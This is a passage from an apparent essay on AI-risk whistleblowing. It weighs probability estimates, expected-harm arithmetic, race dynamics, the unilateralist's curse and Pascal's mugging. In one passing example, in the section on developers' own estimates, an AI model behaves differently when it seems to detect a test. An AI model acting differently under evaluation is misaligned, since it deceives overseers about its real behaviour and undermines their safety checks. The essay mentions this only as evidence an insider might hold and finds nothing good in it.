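*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Yampolskiy's figure is about 10,000 times LeCun's, although the list mixes different definitions of "doom".

One reason for low estimates is that killing everybody would be very hard. The 2022 tournament counted a disaster as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and Astral Codex Ten points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war. Even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because the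 systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if countries built AI into their nuclear decisions.

Some sceptics among FRI's forecasters also thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. This is plausible if dangers grow gradually and with visible warnings, but less reassuring if AI improves very quickly. Optimists and pessimists on FRI's panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

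Whether AI will improve that quickly is therefore a central question in the dispute. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have had better information, or may have spent more time around people who believe in explosive growth, but the interviews don't show which explanation is right.

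Other critics doubt the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told CityNews that the arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to AI companies because they help with recruitment. He may be right about recruitment, but the companies also have a reason to play down the danger, since frightened governments might restrict their products. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

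The sceptics have a stronger case when they complain that the warnings lack detail. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Many AI researchers also worry more about other problems. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This result is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because people can take a danger seriously without it being their main concern.

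The argument that some people would survive a catastrophe supports a low estimate for literal extinction, but it has limited force against a whistleblower because the serious-harm criterion requires far less than extinction. An engineered disease that killed 50 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. An employee may be able to defend an estimate of about 10% for mass death even if they can't defend that estimate for extinction.

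Researchers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is a "low-probability" event. Irving thinks it's about as likely as not, while LeCun thinks it's so unlikely that most people would ignore it. The median estimate of 10% is well below the better-than-even chance that the strict reading requires, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) remarks that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

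### Why the numbers are weak

Axios also suggests that people inside an AI company may say "10%" to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who gives that figure may mean only that they don't expect a catastrophe but think it is too likely to ignore, and they might have said 5% or 20% on another day.

Experts on AI can't show that they are good at predicting AI catastrophes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts necessarily lack such a track record for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because extinction would leave nobody to check them and survival would be only weak evidence for a lower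 estimate. A 1% estimate of the risk this century gives survival a 99% probability and a 10% estimate gives it 90%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

FRI tries to get around this by also asking its panel about nearer events and checking the answers over time. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a *Bloomberg* article calls FRI's polls the best attempt available. The checks are useful, but a forecaster could predict next year's test scores or company revenues very well and still be wrong about an event unlike any before it.

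Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about the automation of every *occupation*, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close, and according to the survey report, the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear. The researchers have presumably thought more about automation than about extinction, so their extinction figures may be at least as sensitive to wording.

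Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts' 2023 survey framed the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. AI Impacts did make a serious effort to reach a broad sample, which is much better than polling a room of volunteers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a similar question was near 50%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes partly to the kind of people who chose to attend. But only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, and nobody knows whether they are more worried than the rest.

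Agreement between sources doesn't always add evidence. When researchers asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, they got an answer of about 10%, close to the median answer from human researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* warns that these aren't independent judgments, because the models probably echo published polls from their training data. Similarly, a researcher who has never worked out an estimate may well give a number she remembers from an earlier survey.

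The survey estimates may be too high or too low, and the faults in the surveys don't indicate which, so the weakness of the estimates is not a reason to assume that the risk is low. The estimates are also too imprecise to distinguish a 9% risk from an 11% risk, and a justification for disclosure shouldn't depend on a difference that small.

### One developer and one disclosure

Surveys of AI researchers address only the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at all. Even a perfect survey would not give an employee the two figures she most needs. These are the probability that one developer's conduct causes a catastrophe and the risk reduction, which is the amount by which a disclosure lowers the probability of the catastrophe.

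Suppose that this probability is 10% by 2100. It covers every developer, every country that might misuse AI, and decades of systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose also that an engineer learns that her company has cut short the safety tests for its next release. With full tests, the release would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and with the shortened tests the chance is 11 in 10,000. Cutting the tests short therefore adds 1 in 1,000. If she goes public, there is perhaps a 20% chance that the company will complete the tests before the release. Going public would then reduce the risk by 20% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 5,000, which is one five-hundredth of the overall 10%.

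The numbers are invented, and the risk reduction could easily be larger or smaller. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, it may make little difference whether her company finishes its tests. But a disclosure that leads to a law requiring every developer to complete such tests could prevent far more harm than her own company would have caused. Her disclosure could also increase the risk, for example if she publishes details that help someone misuse the system.

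The serious-harm criterion concerns the harm that the disclosed conduct threatens, so the most relevant probability is that the developer's conduct will cause a catastrophe. The amount by which disclosure would reduce the risk matters for De George's last condition, which concerns whether publicity would prevent the harm. The 10% figure is only background to both. It shows that fear of an AI catastrophe is common among people who know the field, which makes a whistleblower's concern harder to dismiss as eccentric. But someone who thinks that AI will probably destroy humanity can still believe that a particular release is almost certainly safe, as Hubinger's remark about current models suggests.

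The risk an employee can report is therefore often low-probability, even if the risk from AI as a whole is not.

### When the developer has its own estimate

A company may argue that the risk from a particular release is tiny. The standard warning against taking such arguments on trust is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

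The engineers' figure implied about a 22% chance of at least one loss in 25 independent missions, while the managers' figure implied a chance of about 1 in 4,000. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but this one made the engineers' figure look far more accurate. The programme's final record of two shuttles lost in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, did too.

*Challenger* only partly supports the conclusion that AI employees will be right and their managers wrong. The shuttle engineers knew a great deal about the parts that might fail, and the shuttle had flown often enough to test their estimate. No AI employee has comparable evidence about a catastrophe. At NASA the managers were more optimistic than the engineers, but the pattern may be different in AI. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are",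 according to Axios.

The *Challenger* case does show that a very low official estimate can be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why this problem is especially bad for tiny probabilities. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, that figure holds only if the argument is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a bad model or a slip in arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

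P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. When the calculated risk is tiny, the second product can be much larger than the first.

Suppose a developer calculates that a release has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.000011. That is roughly 1 in 91,000, eleven times the developer's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Even if the developer reduced the calculated risk to 1 in a billion, the overall probability would still be about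 1 in 100,000 unless it also made a flaw in the calculation less likely.

The formula also applies to arguments that the risk is high, but its effect is different. Suppose an employee's reasoning gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 50% chance that her reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is still about 5%. The danger would be negligible only if her reasoning were almost certainly flawed. LeMessurier's calculation may also have been wrong, but he couldn't safely have ignored it.

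The least reliable number in these examples is the risk if the argument is flawed. Nobody has measured it, and a reviewer who thinks it is 1 in 100 will reach a figure nearly ten times as high as one who thinks it is 1 in 1,000. An insider may still have better evidence about whether the argument is sound. She may know that the company skipped a test its calculation depends on, or that the model behaved differently when it seemed to detect a test. If her evidence shows that the calculation has a serious flaw, the reviewer's estimate rises from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 1,000, even though she has made no prediction about a catastrophe herself.

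## Can the size of a harm make up for its low probability?

On the strict reading, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe does not meet the serious-harm criterion, however many people would die. On the expected-harm reading, it can, because a large enough loss makes up for a low probability. How large the loss must be depends on how much harm the disclosure itself would do.

Let *r* be the risk reduction, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of disclosing, measured in the same units as *L*. A disclosure passes if

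*r* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the break-even risk reduction, *C* / *L*. Suppose an employee thinks that breaking her promise and damaging her company would be worth it only to save at least 100 lives. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, her break-even risk reduction is 100 divided by 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 82 million. Any larger reduction would justify breaking the promise and damaging the company.

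An illustration shows how she might estimate *r*. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that one developer is responsible for a fifth of it, or 1%. Her disclosure would cut that developer's share by 1%, from 1% to 0.99%. The risk reduction is then

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Multiplied by 8.2 billion people, that is 820,000 expected deaths prevented, 8,200 times her break-even point.

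Every input here is an assumption. The 5% is the median answer to a question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey that also counted permanent disempowerment, and using the latest round's median would double it. The one-fifth share comes from dividing the risk between companies, which ignores the possibility that a rival might cause the same catastrophe anyway. No data support the final 1%.

The developer's conduct carries an expected toll of 82 million deaths, but only the 820,000 expected deaths that the disclosure would prevent can be weighed against the harm it would do. That figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction of how many people she will save. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, her disclosure makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

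That is awkward for the "harm-preventing view", a common account of what justifies whistleblowing. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes it as the view that whistleblowing is justified if it starts a causal process that prevents serious harm. Taken literally, this would make the employee's disclosure unjustified 9,999 times out of 10,000, and she would probably never learn whether hers was justified. On the expected-harm reading, the disclosure is instead justified if it was worth making on the evidence she had.

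### Ordinary safety decisions

Governments already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley describe how US agencies do this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Researchers find out how much people will pay to lower their risk of dying in a given year by a small amount, often around 1 in 10,000. They may ask people directly, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. From this, agencies calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the value of saving one life on average by slightly reducing many people's risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

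The risk reduction in the illustration is also 1 in 10,000. At the department's lowest figure, it would be worth $700 per person, or $231 billion across 330 million Americans, before any discount for deaths that might be years away. A leak that cost the company a few billion dollars would easily pass a cost-benefit test, even if deaths outside the United States were ignored.

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They argue that a $400 billion programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would lower the chance of such an event over the next decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at the department's lowest figure. Even if the benefit arrived only after ten years, it would be worth $646 billion at a discount rate of 7% a year.

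So it is not unusual to act on a risk that will probably never materialise. But an agency publishes its calculations, takes criticism from people who disagree and answers to an elected government, while an employee may estimate the risk alone and then give away someone else's secrets. The agencies' practice is a good reason to think that probability and severity trade off against each other, but a weaker reason to trust any one person's estimate of either.

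A rule that demanded near-certainty would have strange results. It would let an engineer go public about a fault she knew would kill one person, but not about a fault with a 10% chance of killing a million people, even though the second fault's expected death toll is 100,000. In The Ethics Centre's wording, De George's condition on evidence refers to a "serious and likely danger", and a 10% chance isn't likely in the ordinary sense. But De George requires such evidence only for a *duty* to go public, so one could keep the word "likely" in that condition and still permit the engineer to speak about the second fault.

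### When disclosure makes things worse

The illustration assumed that the disclosure would lower the risk. If it might instead raise the risk, the expected benefit shrinks quickly. If there is a 60% chance that the disclosure lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected gain is (0.6 − 0.4) × 820,000, or 164,000 lives.

| Chance that disclosure lowers the risk | Chance that it raises the risk | Expected effect |
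|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 820,000 lives saved |
| 60% | 40% | 164,000 lives saved |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 40% | 60% | 164,000 lives lost |

Larger stakes don't help with this problem. If the catastrophe would kill twice as many people, every figure in the last column doubles, but none changes sign. At this scale, the ordinary harms of disclosure hardly matter either. An employee who judges them as bad as 100 deaths needs a greater than 50.006% chance of helping, instead of 50%.

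A disclosure that backfired could raise the risk by more or less than a successful one would lower it. If it would raise the risk by three times as much, the whistleblower would need to be more than 75% confident of success for the disclosure to be worth making.

Besides giving dangerous information to people who would misuse it, a disclosure can backfire by changing how the company's rivals behave.

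Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the lower its safety, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Suppose two teams compete, each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. The chance is higher in the second case because a team that learns its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

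But the same formulas can give the opposite result. If the teams are half as hostile and capability ranges only from 0 to 0.4, so that cutting safety matters much more than skill, openness lowers the chance of disaster from about 82% to 73%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model so that luck can let the weaker side win. They again find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, and cut safety to win when they discover they are close. Openness makes the race safer than private knowledge does unless small leads are very likely to decide the winner. They also cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In that case, a truthful leak about a weak rival might have slowed the race.

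*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a further reason for openness. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is high enough, the firms can keep each other to a safe pace, because each knows the other will respond if it speeds up. Hidden progress weakens this arrangement, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. An employee who revealed that her company was secretly far ahead could therefore make restraint easier to maintain. If the risk to the firms is low, though, they race anyway, and her disclosure wouldn't slow them down.

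In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also increased a player's private risk of a setback if they won or tied. People chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. These findings come from exploratory analysis, done after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses, so they need confirming.

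If AI companies behave the same way, news that one of them has skipped its safety tests could encourage the others to skip theirs. But such news also reaches regulators, customers and journalists, and the experiment had no equivalent of these. The players also risked only their own winnings, not a shared catastrophe.

None of the models includes a whistleblower or a regulator, but they do show that an employee can't assume that more openness means less danger. They give her a reason to consider whether her report could speed up a race. A report that the company skipped a test, with nothing about how capable the AI is or how the company built it, seems much less likely to do that than a report that the company is months from a breakthrough. She may be able to report the skipped test without revealing how close the company is to a breakthrough.

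### Several insiders who judge alone

Even careful people sometimes mistake a harmful disclosure for a helpful one. If several people can make the same disclosure, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is higher than the chance that any particular one does. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It affects any decision that each member of a group can make without the others' agreement, even if they all want what is best for everyone.

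Suppose five employees have the same confidential file, and publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging that it would help, and they don't discuss it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%.

With ten employees, the probability would be 89%. There is no matching bias towards silence when publication would be beneficial, because one willing person is enough. If each of the five employees had an 80% chance of recognising a good disclosure, at least one would almost certainly make it.

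The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision of this kind in 1939, when he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an extraordinarily powerful explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could discover the same thing. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to believe that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

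Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such a position make themselves less likely to act alone, such as by requiring a larger expected benefit before acting. In their example, both the true values of possible actions and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1.

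In the case of the five employees, this means she should ask what it would imply if she were the only one to publish. Four people with the same file would have decided against it, which is evidence that she has made a mistake. The strength of that evidence depends on why they kept quiet. McGlynn, writing about the risks that whistleblowers take, mentions slander, threats and intimidation, and notes that people give more weight to losses than to gains when they judge uncertain outcomes. The employee's four colleagues may agree with her entirely but fear for their jobs. She should ask them if she can do so safely.

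Another option is to let the group decide, by holding a vote or imagining how one would go. This gives poor results in some of the most famous whistleblowing cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with the clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do no good, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example as an objection to their own approach. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that they admit history does not clearly favour conformity.

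They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the ones who did damage. They add that even if people have on the whole been too reluctant to act alone, the curse still exists and has merely offset some of that reluctance. They also suggest that the imaginary vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to go ahead.

AI employees already face considerable pressure to stay silent, and adding a strong rule of conformity would be a mistake. The curse seems most important when an employee is considering publishing something she can't take back. If she goes to a regulator instead, she lets someone who may know more than she does decide whether to publish. This works only if the regulator can handle her information. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the California report, warned that by default there might be no clear chain of command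 for processing such information.

### Any breach, any promise, any number

With a break-even point of 1 in 82 million, an employee could seemingly justify almost anything that had even a tiny chance of helping to prevent extinction. That would include publishing her colleagues' private messages or hacking into her employer's servers.

Comparing the options open to her gives part of the answer. Suppose that publishing her evidence has the 60–40 odds described above, for an expected gain of 164,000 lives. Telling a regulator would lower the risk by less, preventing 400,000 expected deaths if it works, but it has a 90% chance of lowering the risk and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected gain is therefore 320,000 lives, nearly twice as much. Telling a regulator also breaks her promise less severely, but the main reason to prefer it is the enormous stakes, which had seemed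 to justify any breach.

This doesn't work in every case. If publishing would lower the risk more than any other option and could not backfire, the expected-harm reading would support it despite almost any harm to the company. That seems acceptable when publishing lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, but it is much harder to accept at 1 in 80 million, because the reading gives full weight to extremely small probabilities.

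People who think a promise is binding, and not just one more thing to weigh, may object to the calculation itself. An employee can include her promise in *C*, but a large enough *L* will then always outweigh it.

Still, very few people think that promises bind whatever the consequences. A man who has promised to meet a friend may break his word to drive an injured stranger to hospital, even if the stranger would probably have survived without him. So a possible death can override a promise. The objection does show that an employee shouldn't treat her promise as negligible simply because the possible harm is so large. She can still owe it to her employer to limit what she discloses, and perhaps to explain why she disclosed it.

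Breaking a promise can also have harmful consequences. If leaks make AI companies more guarded with their own safety staff, an employee should count that as part of the risk her disclosure might create. The harm from that risk grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a large *L* doesn't automatically outweigh it.

The most natural objection to the illustration is that its numbers are made up. Multiplying three guesses together only produces another guess, and an employee who already wants to go public can choose guesses that support doing so.

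The break-even point helps here because she only needs to know whether the risk reduction is above it. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about their own estimates, saying that it often suffices for the risks to "exceed some low value". Suppose that each of the three inputs in the illustration is ten times too high, which makes her estimate a thousand times too high. The risk reduction is then 1 in 10 million. That still means 820 fewer expected deaths, well above the 100 that she thought would justify the cost, so she would reach the same decision.

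She has no such margin if she is unsure whether the disclosure would help. An error that moves her from 60% to 40% confidence turns a large expected gain into an equally large expected loss. So it makes sense for her to spend less time refining her estimate of the probability of extinction and more time finding out what the recipient would do with her evidence, how rivals would react and whether any of it could help an attacker. Those questions are hard too, but people with relevant experience can answer some of them. She should also ask somebody who doesn't share her views to make the same estimates independently.

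### Future generations

The illustration included only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. If a trillion people would otherwise have lived later, and each counts as much as a living person, the loss rises from 8.2 billion lives to about 1.008 trillion, roughly 123 times as much. Reducing the risk by 1 in 10,000 would then save about 101 million lives in expectation instead of 820,000.

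Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to count them this way. Some think a future full of good lives would be an enormous good, and that losing it would be by far the worst thing about extinction. Others think nobody is wronged or made worse off by never being born. The larger total also applies only to extinction or something equally permanent. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest to rebuild might reduce the number of future people very little.

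Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not rely on this larger total. Many people reject the premise, and a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive now for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction. They think the deaths of living people justify spending much more on prevention than governments do, without any appeal to the distant future. On their figures, about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans alive in 2025.

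An employee is in much the same position. If her disclosure would prevent around 820,000 expected deaths, she doesn't need to count the trillion, and leaving it out lets her justify herself to people who don't share her views on population. Including it wouldn't help her decide whether the disclosure would make a catastrophe more or less likely, since a disclosure that backfired would also be 123 times as bad. But it would lower her break-even point from about 1 in 82 million to about 1 in 10 billion, and commit her to acting on chances that almost anyone else would ignore.

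## Should very small probabilities count at all?

An employee who counts future generations has a break-even probability of about 1 in 10 billion, so she will find it hard to refuse anyone with a frightening enough story. Suppose a colleague tells her that publishing all the company's secrets has a 1 in a billion chance of preventing extinction. With about a trillion lives at stake, publishing would save roughly 1,000 lives on average, ten times the number she thought would justify disclosure.

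Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in a 2007 blog post. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. The deal therefore gives him an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

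At first, Pascal sensibly defends himself by trusting large promises less than small ones. If his trust fell as fast as the promises grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. But the mugger gets him to name a single probability for any promise, whatever its size, before saying how much he is promising. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act, such as buying a stranger a pint, affects what becomes of humanity.

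Pascal's reasoning leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines this as the view that, for any modest good you could have for certain and any probability above zero, some finite good is large enough that that probability of getting it is better than the certain good. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) gives the version for harms, in which, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some sufficiently extreme disaster is worse.

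### The case for ignoring them

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, which is called probability discounting. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who wrote in 2019 that small probabilities "should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility". He named the method after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the day and doesn't worry about it.

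Monton's main argument, as Wilkinson reports it, is that people live only once, so gains and losses from very unlikely outcomes probably won't average out over their decisions, as a common defence of expected value assumes. Someone who took a 1 in 10 million gamble every day for 80 years would have only about a 0.3% chance of ever winning. The average over millions of lifetimes therefore matters little to someone who cares how their own life goes.

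Wilkinson thinks this argument is reasonable for choices about one's own life but weaker for moral ones. How well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. A whistleblower's disclosure is mainly for other people's benefit, so his reply applies to her. He admits that the reply isn't decisive, because a person might still care about how much good she herself does.

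Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% chance is negligible, but a weaker reason to distrust the same feeling about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, where it may be correct.

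### What ignoring them costs

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with about a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

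The argument has three steps:

1. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each ticket is better than the one before.
2. If one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
3. So the last ticket is better than the first.

The devil can go on until the probability is as low as he likes, which leads to fanaticism. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism has to reject one of the first two steps, usually the first, because few people want to give up the second. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting the first step "timidity", the view that, at some point, no increase in the reward can make up for a slight drop in its probability.

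A person who discounts small probabilities is timid near the threshold, with strange results. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and Plan A has a 1.005 in a million chance of saving 1,000 people. Plan B is equally likely to work, but 99% of the time when it works it saves 10,000 people, and the other 1% of the time it saves 999. Plan B seems far better. But its chance of saving 10,000 people is just under 1 in a million, so the discounter treats that as impossible and chooses Plan A. (The example adapts one by Beckstead and Thomas about a raffle.)

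The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and that it would not make sense to ignore any of them. If ten million people each hold one ticket for a draw, each is very unlikely to win, but someone will. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises a similar objection about descriptions.

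This matters for AI because a catastrophe could happen in many ways. A company could divide a 1% risk into 100,000 equally likely scenarios, each with its own flaw, attacker and target. Each scenario would then have a probability of 1 in 10 million, and a manager who ignored anything below 1 in a million could dismiss them all. To prevent this, the company would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways a release could kill very many people before comparing the total with any threshold.

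Another way to refuse the mugger is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. The devil's later tickets would then hardly be better than the earlier ones. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about a limit on badness, since an additional year of suffering seems no less bad when there has already been a lot of suffering. A limit can also make the value of an act depend on remote events that the act can't affect. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection, because someone deciding what to do today might first have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt.

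Accepting fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, with a few modest assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward, and must accept that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes. The philosophers in this debate mostly agree that every position has a serious flaw, but disagree about which flaw is worst. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests a middle position, on which a person may leave some long shots unranked against sure things, so that neither is better.

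An AI employee can avoid most of this dispute if she counts only people alive today. The devil's argument works only if the rewards can grow without limit, but an AI catastrophe can't kill more than the 8.2 billion people now alive. If the stakes start at one life and grow tenfold with each trade, they pass that number after ten trades, when the probability is still 99%. She can therefore take a 1 in a million chance of extinction seriously and still refuse the mugger. Her break-even point is 1 in 82 million, and anything much less likely doesn't justify acting, even without a rule that says to ignore it. If she adds a trillion future people, or puts no limit on their number, she faces the mugger's argument again.

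### Parfit's nuclear engineers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives a more practical argument against ignoring small chances. He allows that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he doesn't think a nuclear engineer could ignore the same chance of killing a million people. He thinks small chances matter when they affect very many people or when people take them very many times.

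Parfit asks what would happen if nuclear engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less. A reactor has many components, and each might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who looked at the components one by one would find nothing to worry about. With 10,000 components that fail independently, the chance of at least one such failure is

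1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

each day. Over 100 days it is about 63%.

AI companies also make many decisions that each carry a small risk. They release models, update them, give them access to new tools and delay acting on worrying test results. If the industry made 10,000 such decisions over some years, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, the total risk would again be about 1%. If each decision had a one-in-10,000 chance, the total risk would reach about 1% after 100 decisions.

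The sum is less reliable for AI than for reactor parts because the risks may not be independent. Several releases might be dangerous only if the same theory about AI is true. In the extreme case, either all 10,000 decisions lead to catastrophe or none does, and the total risk stays at one in a million. Adding up the risks gives the highest possible total, so an employee who cites that total should explain why she thinks the dangers differ from one decision to the next. The objection to ignoring the risk of each decision still holds, since a manager who never adds up the risks can't know whether the total is one in a million or 1%.

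A warning about a single release may look trivial for the same reason. The case for disclosure is weak if a company takes a one-in-a-million risk only once, but an employee has something much more serious to report if the company has a policy of taking such risks whenever a product is late. However, she may need documents that cover many releases, which would reveal more of her employer's secrets.

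### Which probability is too small?

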